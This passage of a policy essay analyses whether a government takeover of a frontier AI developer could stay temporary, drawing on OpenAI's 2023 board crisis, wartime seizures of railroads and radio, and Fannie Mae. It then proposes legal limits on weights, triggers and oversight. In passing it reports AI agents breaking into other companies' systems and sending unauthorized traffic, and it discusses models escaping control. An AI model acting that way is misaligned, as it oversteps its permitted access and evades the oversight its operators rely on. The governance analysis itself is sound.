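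The closest case of a change in control is OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, the board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Greg Brockman, the company's president, quit the same day. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) reports that by Saturday, sources were saying the board wanted both men back because of pressure from investors and employees. Instead, the company named a second interim chief executive on Sunday.

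On Monday Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new AI lab. That day nearly 670 of OpenAI's 700 employees signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board brought both men back and resigned. Microsoft had told the staff that it had jobs for all of them. Altman returned on Wednesday with a new board.

OpenAI's directors had the legal right to do what they did, and they lost control of the company in five days. That supports Hallard's view of who holds power at a developer. But he describes people leaving slowly, a few at a time, while OpenAI's staff threatened to leave together and never had to follow through. Signing a letter is also much easier than resigning, so nobody knows how many would have left.

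Conditions at OpenAI in 2023 were unusually good for an employee revolt. Microsoft offered everybody a job, and it already had the computing power and a license to much of OpenAI's technology. The employees wanted Sam Altman back, and many stood to make money from a planned share sale that the crisis had put at risk. A company as dependent on federal contracts as Microsoft might be slower to make such an offer against a government conservator. Hiring 5,300 people over a weekend would also be much harder than hiring 700.

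A conservator should avoid removing a popular chief executive without a very good reason and an explanation that the staff will accept. At the time, OpenAI's board never fully explained why it fired Sam Altman. But if the government took over because the managers were defying it, removing them would be the purpose of the takeover, and the conservator would face staff opposition in its most severe form.

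Who leaves may depend even more on the reason for the takeover than on who is in charge. Hallard's alignment researchers leave because officials are making a model less safe. If the conservator had taken over to contain a dangerous system, they might be the most willing to stay. The researchers most likely to leave would then be those whose projects the conservator had stopped, and rivals would be eager to hire them.

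Albergotti is less worried about departures. He describes technology companies as groups of talented people and thinks a company's failure "usefully scatters them". That may be true for the country, because researchers who leave one US developer will probably join another, but it doesn't help shareholders who expect to get their company back.

### Would automated research make control easier?

Hallard raises the best objection to his own argument, which is that developers are trying to automate their research. He writes that a lab dependent on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks under pressure, but one run by 15 executives who oversee automated research would be more like a defense contractor, which governments know how to handle. A government might only have to wait for developers to automate their research.

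The 2026 figures support part of this. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, according to Financial Express. But the company's workforce also grew by about 170 percent in the year to September, and Anthropic would have had little reason to hire so many people if automation were making them unnecessary. The code figure also doesn't measure the work of deciding what to build or whether an experiment worked, and Hallard's argument is about the people who do that work. CBS News reported that AI could not yet improve itself without people, though Anthropic thought it might be able to sooner than people were ready for.

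Automation probably helps a conservator keep the service running with fewer engineers, but it helps much less with making the next model, at least for now.

Automated research may be unavailable when the conservator most needs it. If a developer's systems have been breaking into other companies' computers, the first precaution is to limit what those systems can do. OpenAI said in September 2026 that it would stop all work in which its most capable models used tools, which automated research needs. A conservator who did the same would again depend on the human staff at a time when some of them were thinking of leaving.

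Automation also makes each month of delay more damaging, because a developer that has stopped falls behind faster if rivals' models speed up their research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as claiming that the company will lose to its competitors unless it succeeds in having AI improve AI. A company that believes this has a lot to lose from a six-month pause.

### The cost of six months

A hypothetical developer with revenue of $40 billion a year and costs of $60 billion would lose $5 billion a quarter. A conservator who kept everything running for six months would need $10 billion, about half the FDIC's estimate of what Silicon Valley Bank's failure cost its insurance fund. If customers responsible for a quarter of the revenue left at the start, the conservator would need $15 billion. Stopping the training runs would save little in the short term, because the developer has already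 promised to pay for the chips.

The FDIC would take such money from its insurance fund. An AI developer has no such fund, so the conservator would need money from Congress, a private lender, or the company itself. Lenders would want collateral, but the developer often doesn't own its chips. Paying $10 million to each of the 200 researchers Hallard considers essential would add $2 billion, which is less than one might expect, although he doubts it would persuade the richest of them to stay.

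Anthropic is much stronger financially than this hypothetical company. Even if its revenue halved and it had to pay the whole $70 billion due within a year, it would lose roughly $15 billion a quarter after its other costs, and its savings at the end of September would cover those losses for about two years. Its conservator might not need public money. OpenAI, which projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026, is closer to the hypothetical company.

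A conservator cannot easily make up for lost time in model development. Suppose the developer's best model is four months ahead of the best open models, and development stops for six months while open models keep improving at the same pace. The open models catch up after four months, and by the end of the sixth the developer's best model is about two months behind models its customers can get for free.

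Estimates of the lag differ. Schneier and Sanders put open models only a few months behind in 2026, but their case for nationalizing the developers relies partly on that gap being small. Hallard wrote in early 2026 that US developers led their Chinese competitors by about seven months, which is a different measure, though Chinese companies make many of the best open models. The table uses both figures and includes a US rival that was level with the developer when the developer stopped.

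| Development stops for | Money needed | Open models that were 4 months behind | Chinese rivals that were 7 months behind | A US rival that was level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | $5 billion | Developer is 1 month ahead | Developer is 4 months ahead | Developer is 3 months behind |
| 6 months | $10 billion | Developer is 2 months behind | Developer is 1 month ahead | Developer is 6 months behind |
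| 12 months | $20 billion | Developer is 8 months behind | Developer is 5 months behind | Developer is 12 months behind |

The figures optimistically assume that the developer restarts at full speed. It would first have to train a new model, which often takes months, while rivals continued to improve. The figures are also pessimistic in one respect, because some open models are trained on the answers of the leading private ones and might advance more slowly if a leading developer stopped. That effect would probably be small, since several other developers would still be working.

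A developer whose model is months ahead also does not automatically win its competitors' customers. Many people will keep using a familiar assistant that is slightly worse than the newest one, and a company that has built a product around one model needs time to test another. But the customers who pay the most for the best coding tools have the strongest reason to switch, and they account for much of Anthropic's growth.

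### How long before there is little left to return?

The earliest danger is a staff revolt, like the one that defeated OpenAI's board within a week. Money is unlikely to run out first, at least at a developer with savings like Anthropic's. If most researchers are still working a month after the takeover, the conservator has probably passed the worst point, although the slow departures that Hallard describes could still follow.

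How long a conservator could keep control without destroying the company depends almost entirely on whether development continues. If the old research team goes on training models, control could probably last a year or more, as long as pay keeps up with rivals' offers. If development stops, the conservator has about three months before the damage becomes serious. Hallard thinks a frozen model falls behind rival private models within a quarter and may be worse within a year than what hobbyists can run at home. At four or five months the company could perhaps still recover, because it would have its customers, staff and claim on scarce chips. By nine months to a year, the owners would mostly get back a brand, some remaining customers and many bills.

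A developer that falls behind can catch up if it has enough money and computing power, but a conservator can't rely on this. Hallard points out that Meta hired top researchers from its competitors for tens of millions of dollars each and had still not caught up by early 2026.

These estimates are rough because no government has tried this, but they are far shorter than the eighteen years at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac or the four at AIG, whose businesses lost little by standing still. A conservator who had to stop development and could not see how to restart it within about three months should start looking for a buyer while the company still had assets worth buying.

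## Would a government give control of an AI developer back?

The argument that a government would keep control of an AI developer rests on four premises. The first is that control benefits the officials who hold it. The second is that these benefits grow as the developer's models improve. The third is that control does not lapse by itself, so it lasts until those officials decide to end it. The fourth is that nobody else, including Congress, a court or a rival company, can force them to end it. If all four are true, a takeover that everyone meant to be temporary could last indefinitely without anyone having voted for nationalization.

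Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac fit the argument fairly well. Controlling them gave the Treasury their profits for years and still gives presidents a tool for housing policy, and neither Congress nor the courts have ended that control. AIG doesn't fit, because owning an insurer gave officials little except bad publicity and shares to sell.

### What officials would gain

A government that controls a developer can use its models without the developer's restrictions, see what its unreleased models can do, and decide who else gets them. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed that unreleased Claude models had found a new way to attack the mathematics behind recent encryption standards, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprinted Axios article. The attack needs an impractical amount of computing, but it alarmed cryptographers enough that they formed an emergency review group. Under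 a conservatorship, the government would have decided whether to disclose the finding, and its codebreaking agencies would have had a strong reason to ask for secrecy.

Control is also politically risky for officials, because voters would blame the president if a developer's AI agents broke into a hospital's computers while a conservator was in charge. Officials also have less risky ways to influence a developer. In the commercial newsletter *The Shareholder's Brake*, scenarica argues that the White House showed in 2026 that it could slow a model's release without owning any of the company. A government with that much influence should find it easier to give up a conservatorship. But influence over releases doesn't let the armed forces use a model in ways its developer has refused to allow, which is what the Department of War wanted from Anthropic.

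The benefits of keeping control grow only if development continues. Officials would have little reason to keep a company that had lost its researchers, because its model would soon be outdated. But if the conservator did the job well, the company would have a better model every few months, and each one would give officials another reason to stay. The risk of permanent control is therefore highest when temporary control works as its supporters hope.

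### The railroads went back

The best evidence against the argument comes from the First World War. In 1917 the railroads employed about two million people and made up around a twelfth of the US economy, according to *A History of Nationalization in the United States* by Hanna, who is sympathetic to public ownership. The companies were in financial trouble and coordinated badly, and the government needed them to move troops and war materials. That December, President Woodrow Wilson took control of nearly all of them under a 1916 law.

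Congress set the terms of federal control of the railroads in the Federal Control Act of March 1918. The companies still owned the railroads, and the government paid them what they had earned on average in the three years to June 1917, which had been profitable. Control could last for the war and a "reasonable time" afterwards, up to 21 months after the president proclaimed that the countries had exchanged ratifications of the peace treaty, but the president could return the railroads sooner. Congress declared the Act emergency legislation that did not prejudge who should own or control railroads in the future.

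The 21-month period never started because the Senate did not ratify a peace treaty, according to the National Constitution Center's *On this day, Woodrow Wilson seizes the nation's railroads*. Congress had to pass another law, the *Transportation Act of 1920*, which ended federal control at 12:01 a.m. on March 1, 1920, and took away the president's powers over the railroads' operations, prices and purchases.

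Some of those involved had wanted the government to keep control. William McAdoo, who ran the railroads for the government, asked for a five-year extension because he thought 21 months was too short to plan improvements to the whole system, according to Sunday Magazine's *McAdoo Talks of the Railways*. The railroad unions backed the Plumb Plan, under which the government would buy the railroads and a board of workers, officials and members of the public would run them. Business groups and much of the press attacked the plan as too expensive, and it failed in Congress.

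McAdoo wanted to keep control of the railroads, but Congress overruled him. The end of the war made it easier to give control back, because it removed the reason for control on a date that everyone could see. McAdoo acknowledged that the law had justified his spending on improvements by the needs of the war. Financial History (2024) adds that managers, shippers and unions had put up with the government's restrictions out of patriotism, which faded once the fighting stopped.

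An emergency at an AI developer would have no event like an armistice to mark its end. Even if a conservator showed that engineers had contained a particular system, officials could say, perhaps sincerely, that the next model would be more dangerous.

### Factories, telephones and radio

The government also gave back most of the factories it took over in the Second World War. It seized companies in labor disputes more than four dozen times during that war, according to Lawfare. In one seizure order, President Franklin Roosevelt told the secretary of war to end control within sixty days of deciding that a plant was as productive as it had been before. Truman (1945), in *Termination of Possession of Certain Property Taken by the Government*, told officials to return property taken under 26 earlier orders "as soon as practicable". Both presidents left officials to judge when these conditions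 were met. Those officials probably had little to gain by waiting, because the army had little use for war factories in peacetime.

Wilson's government returned the telephone and telegraph networks in 1919, although it had a bill ready to nationalize them permanently. According to Hanna, low wages, worsening service and a strike turned the unions against public ownership. In this case government control had become unpopular, and officials would have lost support by keeping it.

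Radio is a closer parallel to AI because it was a new technology with obvious military value. When the United States entered the war, the Navy took over about 50 commercial stations and closed the rest. It later bought patents and installations from two large companies. After the war, Wilson and the secretary of the Navy supported a bill to make this control permanent. The bill failed partly because the Army and other branches of government also wanted radio, and partly because Republicans objected to the purchase of private companies. A second attempt in 1919 failed too.

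The Navy then gave up control, but it refused to return the industry to its former owners because of their foreign connections. Instead, it passed the business to a new American company, the Radio Corporation of America, which had close ties to General Electric. This is good evidence that officials who want to keep a powerful technology can fail to do so, and that its former owners may still not get it back.

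The government was more likely to keep what it had built itself. Wilson began a dam and factories at Muscle Shoals, on the Tennessee River, to make ingredients for explosives. Kim recounts in *Why we need a TVA for AI* that Congress turned down a bid from Henry Ford to buy the factories and lease the dam, and later created the Tennessee Valley Authority, which expanded public control over power in the region and still exists. If a conservator built a data center with public money or trained a special version of a model for the armed forces, the government would probably keep that too, because no former owner could ask for it back.

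### Who could force an exit

The railroads returned to private control under an ordinary law that the president signed. A president who wanted to keep an AI developer could veto such a law, and Congress would then need two-thirds of each house to override the veto. Elections are a weaker check than they seem, because a new president would inherit the same models and the same reasons to keep them.

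Judges made President Truman return the steel mills in 1952, but Congress had not authorized that seizure. If Congress created a conservatorship for AI developers and copied the limits on lawsuits that protect FHFA, courts could do much less to force a return. Rival companies might press the government to give control back, because they would not want to compete with a government-backed developer. The radio case suggests that rival agencies might help even more, since they have influence inside the government and can object to one department having the best models to itself.

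Under some laws, such as the 2008 housing law, government control ends only when officials act to end it. But a bridge bank or a Title II receivership expires on a fixed schedule, and officials have to justify any extension. If an AI developer's models kept improving, a conservatorship without such a limit would probably outlast the emergency that caused it.

### Copies that stay behind

A government could return an AI developer to its owners and keep the developer's models if officials had copied the weights, whereas returning a railroad meant giving it up. Copying leaves the original files intact, and the conservator would control the records of who had copied them, so the owners might never find out.

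The conservator could have good reasons to copy the weights, such as having a government laboratory test a dangerous model or preserving evidence after an accident. Officials who help guard the weights may also end up able to copy them. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) cites a RAND Corporation report that companies may be unable to protect weights from determined foreign states without the government's help.

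A promise to delete copies of the weights would be almost impossible to verify, because a single forgotten or hidden copy would break it. Officials would also learn how the developer chose its training data and which experiments had failed, and they would keep that knowledge after returning control. Copying weights is a clear example of a decision that can't be reversed, and *Who Can Say No?* argues that control over such decisions is meaningful only if someone can stop them beforehand.

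The value of a copy falls over time, though. If nobody improves it, free models may catch up within about a year. The government would stay ahead only if it kept training the model, which takes researchers and a lot of compute. But a few months is long enough to use the model for things with lasting effects, such as finding flaws in a rival country's software.

Suppose the government copies a model in January and returns the company in June. In July the Department of War asks for a model to use in mass surveillance, and the developer refuses. The department can still use the January copy, so it loses only six months of progress. Before the takeover, the same refusal would have left the department without a model from the developer.

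### Power over what a model does

A conservator with the directors' powers could also decide what a model refuses, who may use it and for what. The quickest way to change a model's behavior is to edit the instructions that the developer gives it before each conversation, which takes minutes. Switching off the filters that block dangerous requests is also fast. Further training takes longer and needs researchers, but it changes the model's behavior more thoroughly. The conservator could also give the police access to a model or close a newspaper's account.

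A conservator of an AI developer could influence what hundreds of millions of people read when they ask about an election or a war. No bank regulator gains power of this kind, and FHFA's influence is over who gets a mortgage. The conservator would need some of this power for legitimate reasons, since the models might have to refuse more requests after an accident, for example. Congress could hardly give a conservator the power to make a model safer without also giving it the means to make the model more obedient to the government.

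Constitutional protection might be weak during a conservatorship. Two appeals courts have held that Fannie Mae in conservatorship does not have to respect constitutional rights the way the government does. By that reasoning, a conservator could make a developer's models avoid criticizing the president, although an agency that ordered a private company to do the same would probably violate the First Amendment. Judges might refuse to extend the reasoning to a case in which officials had plainly dictated the models' answers, but no court has had to decide this.

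The developer's staff are a more practical check, since engineers would have to make most changes and could refuse or tell a reporter. But a few people could edit a model's instructions on their own, and users would struggle to notice. Hastings-Woodhouse, who plans for a government-run AI project without endorsing one, wants protected ways for technical staff to dissent and a response plan for "internal power grabs". She designed these safeguards for a project that Congress has set up carefully, and an emergency takeover might have none of them in its first weeks.

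### Regulating a company the state profits from

scenarica gives an example of how ownership could weaken safety rules. OpenAI reached a valuation of $852 billion in March 2026, so the 5 percent stake that it reportedly offered the government would have been worth $42.6 billion. If regulators delayed a model for six months and the company's value fell by a tenth, the public would lose about $4.3 billion on paper. With the 50 percent stake that Senator Sanders proposes, the loss would be ten times as large. Whoever managed the stake would have a duty to point this out whenever regulators considered a delay.

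Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge has also warned that a government with shares in a company might be less willing to enforce rules if doing so lowered the shares' value. Latitude Media's *A government stake in AI means taking on the industry's power problem* applies her point to electricity. Federal regulators were considering how much data centers should pay for the grid improvements they require, and a government that profited from AI developers would have a reason to keep that charge low.

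The government already profits from every successful company through the 21 percent corporate income tax, which brings in a bigger share of profits than a 5 percent stake would. But because the tax applies to all companies, the Treasury loses little when customers move from one developer to another, while a shareholder in OpenAI loses money if they leave OpenAI. The main danger of small stakes is therefore probably that the government would favor the companies it has invested in, especially over start-ups.

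Conservatorship needn't give the state any shares, but if the Treasury lends the company money, officials will want the company to earn enough to repay the loan. This conflict of interest would be worse if one agency ran a developer and regulated its competitors, because it could delay a rival's release while its own company caught up. *Who Can Say No?* points out that governments also regulate companies on which their own operations depend. An army that relied on a developer's models would have a reason to overlook their faults even if the state owned no part of the company.

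Shares have one advantage over the other benefits of control because the government can sell them, as it did with its shares in AIG. Nobody would pay officials to give up influence over a model's output, for example.

### The case against leaving owners in charge

If the government does nothing, the owners keep the power. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, Ackerman (2026) argues that AI is a weapon of mass destruction and that oligarchs cannot be trusted with it. His language is strong, but the worry is reasonable. According to the article in Ya Libnan, many employees of OpenAI and Anthropic believe that the companies' most powerful internal models are no longer safe to release. If the companies keep using those models themselves, a few executives will control systems that nobody else has, and outsiders will struggle to find out how the executives use them.

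The companies partly agree. OpenAI wrote in *A blueprint for a federal framework* that no single lab or company should decide the pace of AI development. On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, suggested that the government should be able to block the training or release of models. He also suggested audits and a pause of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a new model to develop the next one.

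These proposals would let the government stop a developer without running it. A developer that could ignore such orders would still be dangerous, but the danger of unchecked owners is mainly an argument for giving the government the power to stop them. A takeover also gives the developer's capabilities to an executive branch that already commands the armed forces and the police. Defenders of a takeover can answer that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders. That is a serious point, as long as the president's control of the models does not make elections less fair.

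Leaving a failing developer alone might also concentrate power. The most likely buyers are the few companies rich enough to run its models, and a sale to one of them would leave fewer companies in control of AI. A receiver who could refuse such a buyer might do more to spread power than a bankruptcy judge looking for the highest price.

David Sacks, the former White House adviser on AI, made the best-known case against state control in June 2026. He warned that nationalization would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that was already happening (Ma, 2026, *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*). He predicted that a government with its own AI would use it to "curate reality", watch Americans and withhold benefits from people who did not behave as officials wanted. He argued that such a country might beat China in AI and still end up with something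 like China's social credit system.

Some of the replies were about inconsistency. Gizmodo's *The Leopard Is Eating David Sacks's Face* pointed out that Sacks's criticism applied equally to President Trump, who was considering government stakes himself. Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026) accused Trump's supporters of embracing the state ownership they had once called socialism. Both are right about the inconsistency, but it doesn't refute the warning, because if the power is dangerous, it is dangerous under presidents of either party.

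Senator Sanders offers a better reply. He wants public ownership partly because it would let the government block decisions that harm Americans. He and Sacks describe the same power but disagree about how officials would use it. Neither can be sure, because a law that lasts would also give this power to future presidents its drafters did not choose.

Sacks also rejects Amodei's plan for legal limits, which he calls "regulatory capture" because large companies can afford the costs and start-ups cannot. He has a point about cost, although safety advocates answer that smaller models can be dangerous too, especially ones that anyone can download and alter. But opposing both public ownership and binding rules leaves the decisions with the owners, which should make Sacks uneasy given his own fear of concentrated power.

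His warning was mainly about a government that kept control. A conservator would have the same influence over models for a shorter time, which reduces the danger only if control really ends.

### Two kinds of return

A company has gone back to its owners once the shareholders vote again, their directors choose the managers, and the conservator leaves. Those changes are easy to check, but it is much harder to tell whether the balance of power between the state, the developer and everyone else is what it was before the conservatorship.

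Even the railroads did not return to the position they held in 1917. The law that gave them back also extended federal powers over them, and it left the president free to take them over again in wartime. The telephone companies went back to private ownership after the government had consolidated rival operations into national systems.

| | What the owners would get back | What might stay changed |
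|---|---|---|
| Votes and management | All of it, on the day control ended | Managers would know that the government could return |
| Model weights | The company's own copies | Any copies the government had made |
| Training methods | The right to go on using them | Officials and contractors would know them too |
| Model behavior | The power to reset instructions and retrain | Answers people had already received, and uses already made |
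| Customer records | The files | Whatever officials had read or copied |
| Position in the market | The brand and the remaining customers | Lost staff and lost months of development |

Shareholders care mostly about the middle column. Citizens, foreign governments and rival developers have more reason to worry about the right-hand column. Some of its entries would matter even if government control had lasted only a few weeks. After a takeover, a developer might also agree to government requests it would once have refused, because its managers would want to avoid another takeover.

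Conversely, government control can end without the former owners getting their business back, as happened with the radio companies. The Navy lost its control of the industry, which mattered more to everyone else.

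## How could a law limit temporary control and make it end?

Congress could not count on officials to give up control of an AI developer voluntarily, so it would have to include an end to that control in the law that authorized it. Congress could learn how to do this from past takeovers, but nearly every limit that makes control safer also makes it weaker or slower in an emergency.

### A narrow trigger

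In 2008 FHFA's director decided to put Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac into conservatorship and appointed his own agency to run them. This arrangement gives an agency a reason to find problems, because finding them increases its power. Title II of the Dodd-Frank Act requires several bodies to agree, but the FDIC both votes on the takeover and becomes the receiver. New Consensus proposes a law under which a council would choose which technology companies are covered, but the council would include the head of the agency that would take them over. A better law would exclude the future conservator from these decisions.

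Carnegie Endowment (2025) argues that a law on advanced AI should cover large developers as companies, not particular models or uses. That approach suits a takeover law, and a bill from Representative Jay Obernolte, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), offers a possible definition. It defines a "very large frontier developer" as one that has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development in the past three years. Officials could raise these thresholds but not lower them, so the law could miss developers of dangerous models if those models became cheaper to train.

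The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as the risk that a model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion of property damage. The harm must come from the model helping with weapons, committing cyberattacks or serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Falling share prices don't count as property damage. The risk is imminent if it is present or impending.

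This would make a good trigger if the law also required that the developer had disobeyed a lawful safety order or could not carry it out. The bill's broader term, "critical safety incident", includes any loss of control of a model, so it would probably cover the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, after which OpenAI acted to contain its own systems. Insolvency needs a separate trigger, which could apply when a developer cannot pay its debts and its sudden closure would cut off essential services. The law should also bar the government from using a developer's refusal to sell to it as a reason for a takeover.

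If a law allows temporary control only under narrow conditions, that control may begin too late. OpenAI's engineers saw some of their agents' unauthorized traffic in May but did not understand its significance until July, according to *Who Can Say No?*. Nobody outside the company could have acted on it in the meantime.

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes an early-warning body modeled on financial regulation. Developers, contractors and outside researchers would report dangerous capabilities, stolen models and signs that a system was escaping control. The body would pass these reports to specialist groups that had already agreed how to respond. This would probably shorten such delays, though it could not help with warnings that nobody recognized. The paper also concedes that there is no equivalent of a bank's balance sheet to audit, so finding that a developer is dangerous will always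 take more judgment than finding that it is insolvent.

### A judge who can end it

The laws that allow fast takeovers mostly do so by restricting the courts. In AIG's case, the first ruling on whether the government had acted legally came almost seven years after the loan, and by then the government had sold its shares.

A law could instead provide for two reviews. Within 48 hours a judge would examine the government's evidence in private and allow control to begin if the case was plausible. Within 14 days the developer would get a full hearing, at which the government would have to prove its case. If the government lost, control would end that day. Federal law already sets a similar limit on restraining orders issued without hearing the other side, which normally expire after 14 days.

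The developer would also need someone to bring the case. FHFA took over the powers of the directors and shareholders at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, and AIG's shareholders lost their suit because the right to sue belonged to the company. The law should therefore let the old board continue to exist solely to contest the takeover, and require the company to pay the board's lawyers.

Two weeks could still be too long, since OpenAI's board lost control of the company in five days in 2023. A judge who ends a takeover cannot make researchers who have left come back. Until the hearing, the law could at least forbid some irreversible steps, such as selling the business or deleting a model.

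Judges may also find it hard to assess an unfamiliar technical danger in two weeks. Many will defer to the government when it cites national security, as the D.C. Circuit did in Anthropic's case. Court review would probably stop a takeover based on weak evidence or an obvious political motive, but it would be less useful against a mistaken takeover that officials could present as a security matter.

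### A term that runs out

The time limit should start on the day the conservator takes over. If it depends on a later event, it may never start, as happened with the railroads.

Bank law allows a bridge bank to operate for two to five years. That would be too long for an AI developer, which could lose most of its value within a year if development stopped. Six months seems a reasonable first term. A conservator who had stopped development would need an exit ready in about three months.

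A law could make control lapse unless Congress voted to extend it. A president who wanted to keep control of a developer would then need a majority in both houses, and could not keep it just by vetoing a bill to return it.

The law itself could expire as well. ARI (2026), a policy group, proposes a law regulating AI developers that would lapse after nine years unless Congress reauthorized it. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* recommends the same for the early-warning body it proposes, so that a later and more hostile government could not simply inherit it. Congress let the seizure powers in the Defense Production Act lapse in 1953 but has repeatedly renewed other parts of the act.

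A deadline could scare off suppliers and staff, but the more serious problem is that it weakens the conservator's bargaining position. A supplier who knows that the conservator must settle everything by June can hold out for a better price. Suppliers might also hesitate to sign a three-year contract with a conservator who will be gone in six months, though the contract would remain in force because the company signs it. Staff might even prefer a deadline, because someone who dislikes working for the government may put up with it until June but not indefinitely.

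Control could also expire while a system was still dangerous. The law could address this by separating control of the company from orders about particular systems. When the term ended, the managers would return, but a court order to keep a model switched off would stay in force until a judge lifted it. A judge could also bar executives who had defied such an order. If the government still needed to run the whole company and Congress was deadlocked, officials would have to start again with new evidence. This would be a drawback in a long emergency, but without it a government could renew its control by repeating its original claims.

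### Independence from the customer and the lender

Neither an agency that uses the developer's models nor the body that lends it money should be able to choose, instruct or dismiss the conservator. After its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon made a deal with OpenAI for similar classified work, according to Mint's *‘We'll begin restoring access tomorrow’*. A conservator who answered to the secretary of war could remove Anthropic's limits on military use, or ignore OpenAI's faults because the armed forces relied on its models. The lender also has a conflict of interest, as the Treasury's power to block Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac from leaving conservatorship shows.

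*Who Can Say No?* cites a NASA rule that requires a team with separate technical judgment, managers and budget to check software that could endanger astronauts. The paper proposes paying supervisors inside AI developers from a fund to which all the developers contribute. The same fund could pay a conservator, but rivals would then be financing the person running their competitor, so the developers would need to have no say in how the fund spent its money.

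Presidential power is harder to limit. *Collins v. Yellen* let the president dismiss FHFA's director at will, so Congress probably could not protect a conservator who held a similar office. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a board for a government-run AI project. One of her models is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose members must be experts. The president appoints up to five with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. A board is harder to capture than one person, but a president may still claim the right to dismiss its members.

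A judge could instead appoint the conservator, who would answer to the court. The long receivership of California's prison medical care suggests that the six-month limit would have to bind the judge too.

A board might lack people who can do the job. Hastings-Woodhouse warns that publishing machine learning research does not qualify someone to judge catastrophic risks. She suggests recruiting from the government's testing center and from independent safety organizations such as METR. Their staff can judge whether a model is dangerous, but few have managed thousands of employees.

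It would make sense to appoint an experienced manager as conservator and have the board approve the most serious decisions. In Hastings-Woodhouse's plan, a simple majority could decide matters that are easy to reverse, but resuming training after a pause or using a new model inside the project would take a supermajority. She would also confine the board to technical safety as far as possible and leave decisions about strategic use to others.

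### No profit from staying

The net worth sweep gave the Treasury a reason to keep control of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, whose payments never reduced what they owed. A law on AI developers could limit the state to recovering its money plus interest at a fixed rate, with every payment above the interest reducing the debt.

A developer that borrowed $10 billion at 6 percent interest and repaid $3 billion a year would clear the debt in the fourth year, after paying about $11.5 billion in total. Under the terms that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac accepted in 2008, it would pay $1 billion a year forever and still owe $10 billion.

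This rule would give the public the risk of a rescue but little of the reward, and a company's owners should not get a cheap rescue and keep all the profit from recovery. The state can also profit without delaying its exit. The government made most of its gain on AIG's shares by selling them, whereas the sweep paid the Treasury for as long as the government stayed. A less strict law could therefore let the state receive shares but require it to sell them by a fixed date and bar it from collecting dividends or voting in the meantime.

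### What may happen to the weights

The law could list what a conservator may do with model weights: guard them, keep the copies that the service already uses, let evaluators test a model on the developer's servers, and give a judge a sealed copy as evidence. Giving a copy to any other agency would be a crime. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes a similar rule for the reports that developers file. The reports would leave out weights and user data, and officials who used them for other purposes would face penalties.

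A ban on secret copying would be hard to enforce. A ban on using the copies would be somewhat easier, because running a leading model for a whole department takes a lot of computing power and many people, any of whom could report it.

Rules about changing a model are harder to write. If the list of permitted changes were too short, a conservator who discovered that a model was helping people make weapons might have no authority to retrain it. The law could let the conservator make a model refuse more requests or restrict who uses it, but require the board's approval to remove a safeguard or give a new agency access.

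Making a model refuse more can also be censorship, for example if it stops answering questions about a government scandal. Publishing every change to the model's instructions would expose crude censorship but probably not careful retraining. An independent custodian could also take a sealed copy of the weights and instructions on the first day of government control so that the owners could restore the old model later, but this would create another copy that could be stolen.

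New Consensus's ban on deleting a failing developer's data or weights should also bind the conservator, who might want to destroy a model that was too dangerous to keep. A judge could allow exceptions.

If Congress borrowed its trigger from the FRONTIER Act, it would need to change the bill's definition of catastrophic risk, which excludes risks from lawful federal activity. Otherwise, risks from anything officials lawfully did with a developer's models during a conservatorship might fall outside the definition.

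### Public reports

In early August 2026, the Trump administration reportedly finished a voluntary framework for developers of the most advanced models but declined to publish it, according to Center for American Progress (2026). A conservator who could also keep its rules secret would be almost impossible to hold to account.

The law could require a monthly public report on how much the company had borrowed, how many copies of its weights existed, how the conservator had changed its models, and what remained to be done before control could end. Congress could also create a special inspector general, as it did for the Troubled Asset Relief Program, to work inside the company and check the reports. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a similar official for a government AI project.

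Publishing some information too early would do harm. A description of a model's flaw would help attackers, and a monthly count of resignations might cause more of them. Under a useful rule in *Who Can Say No?*, officials may keep the content of a record of an important decision secret, but never the record's existence. If a conservator followed this rule, the public would know that information was being withheld, why, and for how long. The inspector and Congress could see staff numbers immediately, and the public could see them three months later.

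### A plan that names the exit

The largest US banks must already write resolution plans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes similar plans for shutting down or retiring dangerous models, which would reveal hidden dependencies before a crisis. The paper notes that in 2026 Anthropic replaced the commitments to pause in its early safety policy with roadmaps and risk reports. That change is a good reason to make the plans compulsory.

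A shutdown plan covers a dangerous model but not a failing company. New Consensus would require designated companies to keep detailed technical documentation, leave copies of their code with a third party, and prepare to keep critical services running. These measures would help any conservator, even though New Consensus's plans are for turning the company into a public institution.

A conservator with a complete resolution plan would know on the first evening where every copy of the weights was and which accounts could access it. The plan would list the contracts that suppliers could cancel, and the hospitals and public agencies that had no quick substitute for the service. Key researchers could agree in advance to stay for a bonus. The plan would also describe how the company could be returned to its owners or sold, including the conditions for a return and the kinds of buyer the law would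 exclude. Planning these exits in advance might have helped at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, although a plan from 2007 could not have settled who should own them.

Resolution plans have a mixed record. Silicon Valley Bank's plan did not produce a quick sale. An AI developer's plan would go out of date whenever the developer changed its models or suppliers. The developer would also write the plan, and might exaggerate the difficulty of a takeover. Regulators can address some of these problems by testing the plans. *Macro-Prudential AI Governance* proposes exercises, such as a simulated theft by an insider, that measure how long it takes to notice and respond. A regulator could similarly ask the developer to show, on an ordinary working day, that it could block all copying of its weights within an hour.

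Officials must also be willing to use the plan. According to *Who Can Say No?*, the Swiss bank regulator had worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but it had not used its strongest one by the time the bank collapsed in 2023.

### Measures short of a takeover

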